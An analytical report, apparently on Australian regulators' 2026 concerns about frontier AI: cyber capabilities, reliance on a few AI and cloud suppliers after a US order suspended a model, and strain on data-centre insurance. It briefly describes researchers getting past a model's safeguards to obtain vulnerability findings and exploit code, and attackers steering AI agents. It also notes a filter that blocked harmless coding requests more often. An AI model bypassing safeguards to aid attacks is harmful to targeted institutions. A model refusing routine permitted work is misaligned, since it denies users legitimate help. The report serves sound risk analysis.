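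The exact rate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But results from METR, a research organisation that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

These tests leave out much of what protects a large bank. The networks in AISI's April and May tests had no active defenders, and the models started with network access and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore left open whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. In the December test, according to Thesis9, no security team was watching, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off and a setup error gave the model a head start.

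The results are therefore more relevant to a small lender or software supplier with nobody monitoring its systems at night than to a major bank. These firms also matter to the major banks because, as McCarthy Hockey pointed out, intruders can use one company's digital connections as a backdoor into another. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, a criminal group could easily afford to attack a small mutual bank that might not be worth a week of a skilled hacker's time.

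### What other authorities concluded

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a rare joint statement. They forecast that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. McCarthy Hockey quoted their conclusion in the speech APRA published: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In September, Martin wrote that the nature of the transformation remained unclear.

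The Reserve Bank of Australia took a similar view in its October Financial Stability Review. According to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026), the bank said that advances in frontier AI and other technology were reducing the cost and expertise needed for sophisticated attacks on financial institutions and shared market infrastructure. It thought AI might eventually make institutions more resilient, but that the threat could get worse first. Insurance Business reported that in August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, named AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate threat to global financial stability.

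These authorities overlap with APRA's own sources. The Australian Signals Directorate belongs to the Five Eyes group, and the Reserve Bank took part in APRA's roundtables. Their agreement shows that APRA's view is mainstream, but it provides weaker evidence for that view than several independent investigations would.

### Had the threat escalated by November?

The models' capabilities had clearly grown by the time Lonsdale spoke, but it is harder to show that attacks had grown too. In June, the research group Epoch AI reported sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, but its launch had caused no catastrophe. This is a reasonable reply to the most alarming predictions, but attackers may need months to put a new tool to use, and the threat can escalate without a catastrophe.

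Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation of these vulnerabilities.

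Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had described incidents in which attackers used security-testing software to direct AI agents. Cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to other models had made this affordable, so safeguards on the leading models offer only partial protection. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously unavailable.

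The two reports are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can increase while total exploitation stays much the same if criminals use AI for attacks they would previously have carried out by hand. The November report is the best support for Lonsdale's word "escalated", although the NCSC published it 12 days after his remark was reported and it concerns British organisations in general. The report also fits the NCSC's view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

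Australian evidence is thinner. Insurance Business cited a survey by the insurer QBE in which half of the businesses had suffered a cyber incident in the previous 12 months. Just over a quarter of those thought AI had played a part, or roughly one in eight of all the businesses surveyed. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and insurers benefit commercially from concern about cyber risk. The survey also covered businesses in general, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed against banks or superannuation funds.

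### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Defenders can use the same models. In the speech APRA published, McCarthy Hockey argued that AI would help institutions find and patch vulnerabilities faster than anything else could, and urged them to "fight fire with fire". She cited a World Economic Forum paper that found 77 per cent of organisations were using AI in cyber security, and almost nine in ten of those said it made them more efficient. The record numbers of patches in the autumn are better evidence that AI helps defenders, because once everyone has installed a patch, no attacker can use that flaw again. If AI removes old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, software could eventually become much safer than it was before Mythos.

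Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now. According to Martin, Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, so AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. A criminal loses very little if their agent crashes a target's server, but a bank causes its own outage if its defensive agent mistakes ordinary payments for an attack and blocks them.

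Faster patching carries a similar danger, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect. Smith recalled the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company disabled 8.5 million Windows devices and hit critical systems at banks, airports and hospitals. CrowdStrike's own checks had missed the fault. A bank that skips tests before installing patches may therefore replace one kind of disruption with another. To patch faster safely, it needs automated testing and a quick way to reverse a bad update, both of which are harder to set up on outdated systems.

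Participants in the Australian roundtables saw promise in using AI to detect vulnerabilities, review code and respond to incidents, but little of it was yet well governed or ready for use at scale. APRA and ASIC say defensive AI brings new risks if poorly governed and cannot replace basics such as timely patching and reliable backups.

The balance probably differs between institutions. A large bank that can test and install patches automatically may benefit from a scanner that finds its flaws early. A small fund with old systems and few specialists may mostly get a longer list of unfixed problems from the same scanner. McCarthy Hockey acknowledged that smaller organisations tend to lag in defensive AI, and APRA expects organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learn with peers and suppliers. This would help, but firms would still need someone available to fix the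 flaws they are warned about.

### The risk to encryption

APRA also links AI to the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. Banks use encryption to keep payments and customer records secret, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them. No such machine exists yet. McCarthy Hockey said that until recently people had thought it was more than 10 years away, but that advances in computing, including AI, had led to speculation that it could arrive years earlier. That speculation is weak evidence for a date, and APRA has not given its own estimate.

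Institutions have a reason to change their encryption before anyone knows when a capable quantum computer will exist, because thieves can copy encrypted files now and read them later. If someone steals a superannuation member's records today, the fund changes its encryption in five years and a capable quantum computer appears in twelve, the thief can still open the stolen copy, because the new encryption protects only the fund's own files.

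The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to have a plan for post-quantum encryption by the end of 2026 and to begin the move by the end of 2028. APRA wants institutions to at least start mapping where they and their suppliers rely on encryption, and said in June that it would step up its supervision of this work over the coming year.

AI could also threaten encryption without a quantum computer, by finding a mathematical shortcut that people have missed. This strengthens the case for the mapping APRA wants, because banks need to know where they use an encryption method before they can replace it. They also need to be able to change methods more than once, since researchers using AI could find weaknesses in the new ones too.

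## Dependence on a few AI and technology suppliers

An institution can patch its own software and map its own encryption, but other companies run many of the systems it depends on. APRA's first System Risk Outlook, published in November 2025, reported that some of the largest institutions had around 150 material service providers on average. A material service provider is an outside company that an institution relies on for a critical operation or that exposes it to material operational risk. With this many suppliers, failures are routine. If each of the 150 failed independently on one day in a thousand, at least one would fail on about one day in seven.

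### Four kinds of supplier risk

Suppose a small Melbourne company writes claims software, runs it on its own computers and sells it to a single insurer. If the company goes bankrupt or the software breaks, the insurer can't process claims. The insurer's only supplier risk here is third-party risk, the risk of relying on an outside company.

The Melbourne company then adds a feature that sends claims to another company's AI model to summarise. The insurer has no contract with the model's developer and may not know it exists, but it loses the summaries if the developer fails. Risk from a supplier's suppliers is called fourth-party risk.

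If 20 more insurers buy the software, all of them could lose it on the same day, which is known as concentration risk. A single insurer can also create this risk by using one model for claims, fraud checks and customer service.

If the developer is American, the US government could order it to stop serving foreigners, which could cut off the service even when all the technology is working. This is called sovereign access risk. The insurer can reduce the chance of an ordinary failure by examining the Melbourne company's accounts and backups, but it can't use those checks to predict a foreign government's decisions.

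### Why a shared supplier changes the risk

Suppose five banks use AI to screen payments for fraud, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing its AI supplier on a given day. If they use separate suppliers whose failures are unrelated, the chance that all five lose their AI on the same day is 0.01 to the power of five, or one in ten billion. If all five share one supplier, the chance is one in a hundred.

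| | Five independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks without AI on a given day | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Days a year on which at least one bank is affected | About 18 | 3 or 4 |
| How often all five are affected together | Once in 27 million years | 3 or 4 days a year |

The shared supplier causes fewer outages, but each one affects all five banks. Many customers can use another bank's card if only their own bank's payments stop, but many people have no alternative if payments stop at all five banks at once.

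No bank can see this risk in its own records, because its chance of losing its supplier is 1 per cent whether or not other banks use the same one. The risk only shows up when the banks' lists of suppliers are compared, and APRA collects data on material service providers partly for this purpose. Participants in the 2026 roundtables also wanted the industry to map its dependencies together, but APRA and ASIC pointed out that firms sharing commercially sensitive information may need an exemption from competition law.

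APRA called a Microsoft outage in November a "near miss" for the financial system, Bolivar reported. Microsoft did not believe a cyber attack was the cause, according to the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, who was quoted on 13 November in CNA's *Australia's spy agency, federal police hit by Microsoft outage* (2026). The outage supports APRA's concern about common suppliers, but it is not evidence about AI suppliers in particular.

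Sharing a supplier can still be the right choice, because a large supplier may be safer than many small ones. It can afford spare data centres and staff who watch for intruders all night. Suppose the shared supplier in the example fails on one day in 1,000, while the small ones fail on one day in 100. Each bank then has good reason to choose the large supplier, because it is ten times less likely to lose its AI on any given day, but all five banks will lose it together about once every three years.

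The effect on the system as a whole depends on how much worse a joint failure is than separate ones. If a joint failure does the same harm as five failures on separate days, the large supplier cuts the total harm by 90 per cent. If it does more than ten times as much harm, the small suppliers are better for the system, even though each bank prefers the large one. The better choice probably varies between services. Five insurers that lose claims triage on the same day will annoy customers about as much as if they lost it on different days, but five banks that can't process payments could stop much of the country's shopping.

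### What APRA's review found about suppliers

In its April letter, APRA reported that some institutions in its late 2025 review depended heavily on one provider for several AI uses. In June, McCarthy Hockey described this as heightened concentration risk across the financial system. The finding shows that some institutions could lose several functions at once, but not that they depend on the same provider. Few companies make leading AI models, so some of the institutions probably shared a provider, but APRA has not published how many.

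Few institutions had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. An insurer that changes its claims triage model, for example, has to reconnect its claims system, rewrite instructions that staff had adjusted to the old model, and then measure how often the new one sends claims to the wrong queue. If it has never tried this, it can only guess whether the change would take days or months.

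APRA also found that contracts had often not kept up with how institutions used AI. It saw limited evidence of terms that gave institutions the right to audit providers or that covered model updates, incident notification and changes in data handling. Without such terms, a supplier may be free to switch an insurer to a model the insurer has not tested.

AI is also increasingly part of software that institutions buy for other reasons. The buyer may be unable to find out which foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build products on) the software uses, or what data the developer trained it on. Two banks may deliberately choose different software companies and still depend on the same AI developer. APRA expects institutions to map the whole supply chain, including fourth parties (their suppliers' suppliers). That expectation is reasonable, but a small superannuation fund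 has little power to make a global software company answer its questions.

### How many suppliers are offshore

In APRA's November warnings, Recamara reported that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. This figure is hard to interpret because it is not clear how APRA chose the 100. The most likely source is its data on material service providers, in which case "top" may mean the companies that the most institutions use or those that support the most important operations.

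The meaning of "offshore" is also unclear. An American cloud company might serve an Australian bank from a data centre in Sydney, under a contract with the cloud company's Australian subsidiary. The supplier is onshore if APRA counts by the location of the computers or by the contract, and offshore if it counts by ownership. The location of the computers matters if an undersea cable breaks, but ownership probably matters more if the US government issues an order. A count by location would therefore leave out some of the companies most exposed to sovereign access risk.

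If the almost 50 American suppliers in Bolivar's report are from the same list, American companies make up about 60 per cent of the offshore suppliers and nearly half of all 100. No other country could then account for many more than 30. This concentration supports APRA's focus on decisions made in Washington.

However, neither figure measures concentration. The system would be diverse if 100 suppliers each served a different bank, even if 80 of them were abroad, and highly concentrated if every bank used the same Australian company.

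### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to about 50 large American companies, according to the June speech that APRA published. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by early June 2026 through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

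Three days later, at 5.21 pm on Friday in Washington (early Saturday morning in Sydney), Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available.

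A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026). Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported that the government feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, and that the models could be used in cyber attacks.

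The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. A bank using the model would have lost access to it regardless of who was right, and McCarthy Hockey said APRA could learn from the order without judging its merits.

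The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about 19 days after the order. Foreign users of Mythos 5 may have waited longer, because Anthropic was still working with the government on 30 June to extend access to its international partners.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic agreed, as conditions, to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

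The suspension proves that a foreign government can take away an AI model overnight, but it is much weaker evidence that Australian institutions were already vulnerable. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a bank to build a critical operation around it, and customers could go back to older models. The same order would do far more damage if it applied to a model that banks had used for two years.

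Restricting a model could also affect companies that never bought it directly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might need controls on internal tools and AI agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. An American software supplier might therefore have to switch off a feature for its Australian customers, who would then discover a fourth-party risk.

Fable 5 also shows why APRA wants better contracts. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. The model returned in July with a new safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had security reasons for both decisions, but a bank would still have needed to check whether its privacy commitments allowed the data retention and whether its programmers' tools still worked.

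### Other limits on access

OpenAI was also affected. Sobhan reported that it had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. In early June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Australian institutions may therefore have to wait for some new models even when nobody has found a problem with them. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI supply.

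A supplier can also limit access on its own initiative. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A pause like this is less disruptive than the June order because customers need not lose the models they already use. But a bank that had planned its cyber defences around the next model would have to change its plans.

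### Which fallbacks would work

APRA expects institutions to have credible fallbacks where AI supports critical operations. Whether a fallback works depends on what has failed.

| Fallback | The developer's model fails | The cloud fails | The US restricts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another cloud | Only if the fault is limited to one cloud | Works | Fails |
| Another US developer's model on the same cloud | Works | Fails | Works unless the US restricts both |
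| Another US developer's model on another cloud | Works | Works | Works unless the US restricts both |
| Open-weight model on the institution's own computers | Works | Works | Works for a copy it already has |
| Staff doing the work by hand | Works at lower volume | Works at lower volume | Works at lower volume |

A second AI provider helps less if both providers use the same cloud. Suppose an insurer uses a model from each, and each model is unavailable on 1 per cent of days because of its own faults. If the faults are independent, the insurer loses both models on the same day about once in 27 years. If both models also run on a cloud that fails on one day in 500, it loses both about once in 16 months.

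Using a second American developer may not be enough, because in June the US government was restricting the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buying from several clouds would not have helped either, because the order covered Fable 5 whether Anthropic sold it directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Older models were still available, so an institution could have protected itself by keeping one tested and ready. An insurer could run its backup model on the same monthly sample of claims that it uses to check its main model, so that it knows the backup's error rate before it has to switch.

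An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. No supplier or government can remotely switch off a copy on an institution's own computers. Small versions need little equipment, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in November about running a version of Qwen, a Chinese model, on a laptop. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. This suggests that open models can do some useful security work, but the vulnerabilities were fairly simple, so the result does not show that Kimi could replace Fable 5 on harder tasks.

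A bank that runs a model itself takes over work that its supplier used to do. It has to buy the computers, secure them and employ people who can maintain the model. A large bank can probably manage this, but a small mutual may end up with a less reliable service than the one it was trying to protect. A Chinese model also carries political risk, since the Australian government could tell institutions not to use it.

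Manual work is the simplest fallback, but AI can make it harder to return to. The claims team that handled 5,000 claims a month with AI had handled 1,000 by hand. If it lost the model for 19 days, as Fable 5's users did, and went back to manual work, about 2,500 claims would pile up. The insurer could pay the most urgent ones first and ask other customers to wait. But a bank's staff cannot check every card payment for fraud in the second or so before a shop needs an answer, so the bank would need simpler automatic rules, such as blocking unusually large payments.

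Roundtable participants also wanted institutions to show that they could reconnect to a supplier under time pressure. If hackers have broken into a supplier, a bank has to decide when it is safe to reconnect, and customers may press it to do so too early.

### British and European powers over suppliers

APRA tries to influence suppliers mainly through the institutions it supervises. In its first Outlook, it noted that many service providers were overseas and outside the reach of Australian regulation.

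The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms and also lets financial authorities directly oversee critical technology providers. According to Technology Record's *Issue 33* (2024), such rules in Europe and the United Kingdom brought Microsoft's cloud business under the direct oversight of financial regulators for the first time. The European authorities decide which providers are critical, and can then demand information from them, inspect them and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties on a provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Their first list of critical providers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

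In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Bank of England and the other financial regulators can then give the supplier directions and make rules for its services to the financial industry.

Direct oversight lets one regulator inspect a cloud company's backups on behalf of hundreds of institutions, and a supplier will find it harder to ignore a regulator than a small fund. But neither the British nor the European regime could have brought Fable 5 back in June, because their financial regulators cannot overrule the US Commerce Department. These powers are therefore better suited to dealing with outages and weak controls than with the risk that a government blocks access.

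Australia is also a smaller market than the European Union, so an AI developer might delay releasing its products in Australia if it had to accept separate inspections there. APRA could reduce that risk by relying on inspections that British or European authorities had already carried out. In November 2025 APRA was working with Australia's other financial agencies on how to oversee critical suppliers in future, and it said in its April letter that its plans for supervising AI would include engaging with AI suppliers.

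## Why data centres strain insurance capacity, and who bears the investment risk

Australian institutions rely on AI and cloud companies that run their services from data centres. The largest data centres now cost more than insurers are used to covering in one place. The November Outlook says, in Wood's words, that the scale of data centre investment "is stretching available insurance capacity".

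It is unclear whether APRA meant capacity in Australia or worldwide. The distinction matters less for the largest sites, because Australian insurers would rarely cover them alone. A broker arranging cover for a campus in western Sydney would also approach insurers in London and Singapore, and the Australian insurers would buy reinsurance from global companies. A building boom in Texas can therefore reduce the capacity available to an owner in Sydney.

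### What "stretched" means

Suppose a data centre owner needs A$1 billion of cover. The cover is expensive if insurers will supply all of it but charge twice as much as last year. Capacity is stretched if the owner's broker can find the full amount only by approaching almost every insurer in the market and accepting poor terms from the last few. It is exhausted if the broker gets to A$700 million and no insurer will add more at a price the owner could reasonably pay. The site is uninsurable if no insurer will take even a small share, as might happen with a building on land that floods every second year.

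The first three conditions can turn into one another because capacity depends partly on price. If premiums rise, some insurers will offer more cover, so capacity that seemed exhausted may be available at a higher price.

Reports about the United States use stronger language than APRA did. Sanjose (2026), in *Data center scale is maxing out US insurance limits*, reported that construction was moving into storm-prone states and making the capacity problem worse. Snape (2026), in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*, asked what happens when projects of more than US$20 billion overwhelm traditional models of capacity. Hyperscale sites are the very large ones that serve the biggest cloud and AI companies. APRA's warning, as Wood reported it, could be true even if every data centre in Australia had all the cover its owner wanted.

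### How insurers cover a large site

The owner and builder of a data centre buy construction cover, which pays for damage to the unfinished work. They can add cover for income lost if damage delays the opening. The value at risk rises sharply near the end of the project, when the servers arrive.

Once the site opens, the owner needs operating cover, which usually has two parts. Property damage cover pays to repair or replace buildings and equipment. Business interruption cover replaces the income the owner loses during the repairs. A large campus typically opens one building at a time, so construction and operating policies may both be in force on the same site, and a welder working on the fourth building could start a fire that damages the first. The tenant may also own the servers and insure them separately, but the same fire would still lead to claims on both the owner's and the tenant's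 policies.

Business interruption cover normally pays only if physical damage caused the interruption. Wood (2026), in *The data centre risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, wrote that three prudential regulators had given three answers on data centre risk, none of which dealt with who pays when a facility goes offline. If hackers shut down a campus for a week without physically damaging it, its owner could lose a week's income and have no claim under an ordinary property policy. A bank that relied on the campus would be in a similar position, since the owner's policy protects only the owner. More insurance capacity for fire and storm damage would not cover these losses.

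Insurers limit how much they can lose on one site by setting a maximum line, which is the most they will pay for a single risk. An insurer with A$2 billion of capital might set this at A$100 million, so that a total loss would cost it 5 per cent of its capital. It could probably make more money in a normal year by taking a larger share, but a single fire could then ruin it.

Owners of large sites seldom need cover for the full value, because one event is unlikely to destroy everything. Engineers look at fire walls, shared equipment and the distance between buildings to estimate the largest loss one event could plausibly cause, known as the estimated maximum loss. The estimate depends on judgement, so two engineers may give different answers for the same site.

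### The A$12 billion campus

A hypothetical campus has four buildings worth A$3 billion each, including servers. Engineers assume a fire that destroys one building (A$3 billion), damages its neighbour and the shared power equipment (A$600 million), and costs the owner A$1.2 billion in income during rebuilding. The estimated maximum loss is A$4.8 billion, equal to 40 per cent of the campus's A$12 billion value.

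In this example, the owner's broker finds 25 insurers that each offer a line of A$100 million. Together they supply A$2.5 billion, and the broker still has A$2.3 billion to find. The gap exists because the campus is very large compared with what each insurer will risk on one site, not because any insurer is short of money.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the engineers' estimate:

| Estimated maximum loss | Cover needed | Cover the 25 insurers offer | Result |
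|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A$2.4 billion | A$2.5 billion | A$0.1 billion to spare |
| 30% | A$3.6 billion | A$2.5 billion | A$1.1 billion short |
| 40% | A$4.8 billion | A$2.5 billion | A$2.3 billion short |
| 60% | A$7.2 billion | A$2.5 billion | A$4.7 billion short |

If better fire walls persuaded the engineers to halve their estimate, the shortage would disappear without any insurer offering another dollar.

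Who pays for a smaller fire depends on how the broker arranges the A$2.5 billion of cover. In a layered programme, one group of insurers pays the first A$500 million of any loss and another group pays the next A$2 billion. The owner bears only the loss above A$2.5 billion. Alternatively, each insurer takes a fixed share of every loss up to A$4.8 billion. The 25 insurers then cover about 52 per cent of any loss, however small, and the owner bears the other 48 per cent.

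| Cost of the fire | Owner pays, with layers | Owner pays, with fixed shares |
|---|---|---|
| A$0.8 billion | Nothing | About A$0.4 billion |
| A$2.5 billion | Nothing | About A$1.2 billion |
| A$4.8 billion | A$2.3 billion | A$2.3 billion |

The table leaves out the excess, the first part of a loss, which the owner normally pays. An owner would prefer the layers because small fires are far more common than catastrophic ones. For the same reason, insurers in the bottom layer charge more for each dollar of cover than those above them.

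Reinsurance lets insurers offer larger lines. An insurer that wants to risk only A$40 million of its own money can offer A$100 million if reinsurers take the other A$60 million. But if 20 of the 25 insurers buy that reinsurance from the same company, that company would hold A$1.2 billion of the risk on one campus. It may well refuse to take on that much, and several insurers would then have to reduce their lines at the same time. A broker who counts insurers can therefore overestimate how much independent capacity the market has.

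### When several sites share a risk

An insurer must also consider its other customers. Suppose each of the 25 insurers will risk no more than A$150 million on a single hailstorm. Two more campuses then open in the same part of western Sydney, close enough for one storm to hit all three. If an insurer divides its limit equally, it can offer each campus A$50 million. The original campus can now get only A$1.25 billion from the 25 insurers, half as much as before, although the campus itself hasn't changed. Insurers call this build-up of exposure to one event accumulation.

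Insurers can assess accumulated exposure to weather more easily than exposure to shared infrastructure, because they can add up the insured values within an area on a map. Sites 100 kilometres apart may depend on the same substation, cooling contractor or fibre network. *Data centre losses could cross policies and portfolios, Asia-Pacific insurers warn* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that shared power, contractors and networks make a loss harder to trace, which complicates business interruption cover and the modelling of accumulation. A damaged substation could lead to claims from three campuses whose own buildings are unharmed, if their policies cover damage at a supplier's premises. An insurer that doesn't know about the shared substation may think it holds three separate risks.

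As with banks' shared suppliers, the common dependency is not visible in any single contract. Companies may also have commercial or security reasons not to disclose where their power and network connections run.

### Ways to fill the gap

The owner of the A$12 billion campus could seek the missing A$2.3 billion of cover in several ways. It could ask the same insurers for larger lines. To cover the whole A$4.8 billion themselves, each would have to offer A$192 million, nearly twice its current line. Some might agree for a high enough premium or if the owner improved fire protection, but an insurer worried about accumulation would probably refuse.

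It could also use a special facility, in which a broker gets a group of insurers to commit money in advance to a certain type of project. This saves time and may bring in insurers that don't usually cover data centres. But if a facility's members were already offering lines, some of its capacity is not new.

A third source is the owner's own money. Large companies often set up a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers their risks. Insurance Business' *Data centres are minting a new insurance market* (2026) reported that captives wanted to take part in data centre cover. A captive can be cheaper than outside insurance, and some can buy reinsurance directly. But the owner still bears any risk the captive keeps, so a captive adds protection for lenders only if it holds enough capital to pay claims.

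Investors can supply cover too by buying catastrophe bonds. They receive interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds suit storms and earthquakes better than fires, because investors can use established models to estimate how often a storm of a given strength will strike a region. Finally, the owner can persuade its lenders to accept less cover.

A broker might combine these options as follows:

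| Source | Additional cover |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 25 insurers double their lines | A$1.0 billion |
| Special facility | A$0.6 billion |
| Owner's captive | A$0.2 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | A$0.2 billion |
| Lenders accept a lower limit | A$0.3 billion less needed |
| Total | A$2.3 billion |

Stretched capacity might mean that the project goes ahead, but its cover takes longer to arrange, costs more and leaves the owner or its lenders with part of the risk. If the owners of half a dozen similar campuses were looking for cover in the same year, the last one might not find it.

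### How short cover was in 2026

The evidence of a shortage comes mainly from the insurance trade, and much of it concerns the United States. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. But whether a site has enough cover depends on its estimated maximum loss, not its total value. A US$20 billion campus with US$10 billion of insurance has half its value uninsured. If engineers estimate its maximum loss at 40 per cent of its value, or US$8 billion, it still has US$2 billion more cover than that estimate requires.

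The broker Willis, by contrast, thinks some data centres buy too much insurance. Rosanes (2026), in *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*, reported its view that demand for capacity at many sites was outpacing proper measurement of the risk. Willis has an interest in saying so because it sells risk analysis, but it also earns money by arranging insurance, so it has little reason to exaggerate how many customers buy too much. If Willis is right, some owners are using up capacity that others need, and better engineering estimates would relieve part of the strain.

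New capacity was also arriving. In July, the broker Aon raised the limit of its data centre programme to US$5 billion (Rosanes 2026, *Aon expands data centre insurance programme to US$5bn amid capacity crunch*). If one site could use the full limit, it would be more than enough for the A$12 billion campus, but US$3 billion short for a US$20 billion campus with the same 40 per cent estimate. The same report included a forecast that data centre premiums would nearly double by 2030. If this means total premiums across all data centres, the increase could come from a doubling in the number of data centres, with no rise in the price of cover. Brokers like Aon benefit when owners believe capacity is scarce, because owners then need more help to find it.

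In August, an executive at Lockton, another broker, similarly said that campuses worth several billion dollars required new approaches to concentration and to arranging cover (Snape, 2026, *Data center buildout pushing insurers toward reinsurance and global capacity*). This is at least consistent with the arithmetic above, in which local insurers run out of capacity well before the campus is fully covered.

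S&P Global Ratings assesses insurers' financial strength and does not earn brokers' commissions. Its analyst Delpuech (2026), in *Viewpoint*, called hyperscale campuses the latest growth opportunity for insurers and reinsurers, under a headline about the boom putting them to the test. The opportunity is also a test because an insurer that wants to grow may take larger lines than it should. A regulator would have reason to worry about that as well as about sites without cover. It isn't clear which of these concerned APRA more in November.

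The broker Marsh reported that commercial property insurance became cheaper worldwide during 2025, so insurers had plenty of capital available before the warning. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures are a year old and apply better to ordinary offices and factories than to giant campuses. An insurer can cut its price for a warehouse and still refuse to risk more than A$100 million on a single site.

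Australia's position is harder to judge. Insurance Business reported that the country wants to be a major destination for data centres. In June 2025, Amazon announced plans to invest A$20 billion in its Australian data centres by 2029. In US dollars, this five-year national programme costs less than one of the largest American projects, and Amazon will spread it over several sites. Australian owners may therefore find it easier to insure each site. But they still compete with American campuses for reinsurance, and accumulation would be a problem if most of them built in the same parts of Sydney and Melbourne.

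This evidence supports the word "stretching" reasonably well. Brokers, a rating agency's analyst and APRA all saw the same pressure, though they were probably looking at the same few hundred large projects and talking to many of the same insurers. The evidence that capacity was exhausted is much weaker, and there is no evidence that insurers regarded data centres as uninsurable.

### Who lends the money

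Technology companies once paid for much of their building out of profits. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank, said in its October 2026 Financial Stability Review that AI-related companies were increasingly borrowing to fund large projects. Xinhua reported that the bank expected the industry to become more important in public and private credit markets, which would expose a wider range of investors to the boom.

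Some of the borrowing does not appear among the technology companies' own debts, because a company can set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one campus. The vehicle borrows most of the money, builds the campus and rents it to the technology company, whose rent repays the loan. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim the campus and any rent still due under the lease, but not the technology company's other assets. The RBA thought these arrangements could create exposures and links that are hard to see. A pension fund might own shares in the technology company, bonds issued by its vehicle and a stake in a private fund that has lent to the same vehicle, and count them as three different investments.

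International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) described a complex funding network of large technology companies, banks, insurers, project vehicles, private credit firms and institutional investors. It reported that creditors were demanding more clarity about this network.

### Why lenders require insurance

If the campus burns down, a lender to a special purpose vehicle has little to rely on except the insurance. Loan agreements therefore usually require the borrower to keep the site insured, and often direct insurance payments to the lenders first. Letting the cover lapse can put the borrower in default even if it has never missed a repayment.

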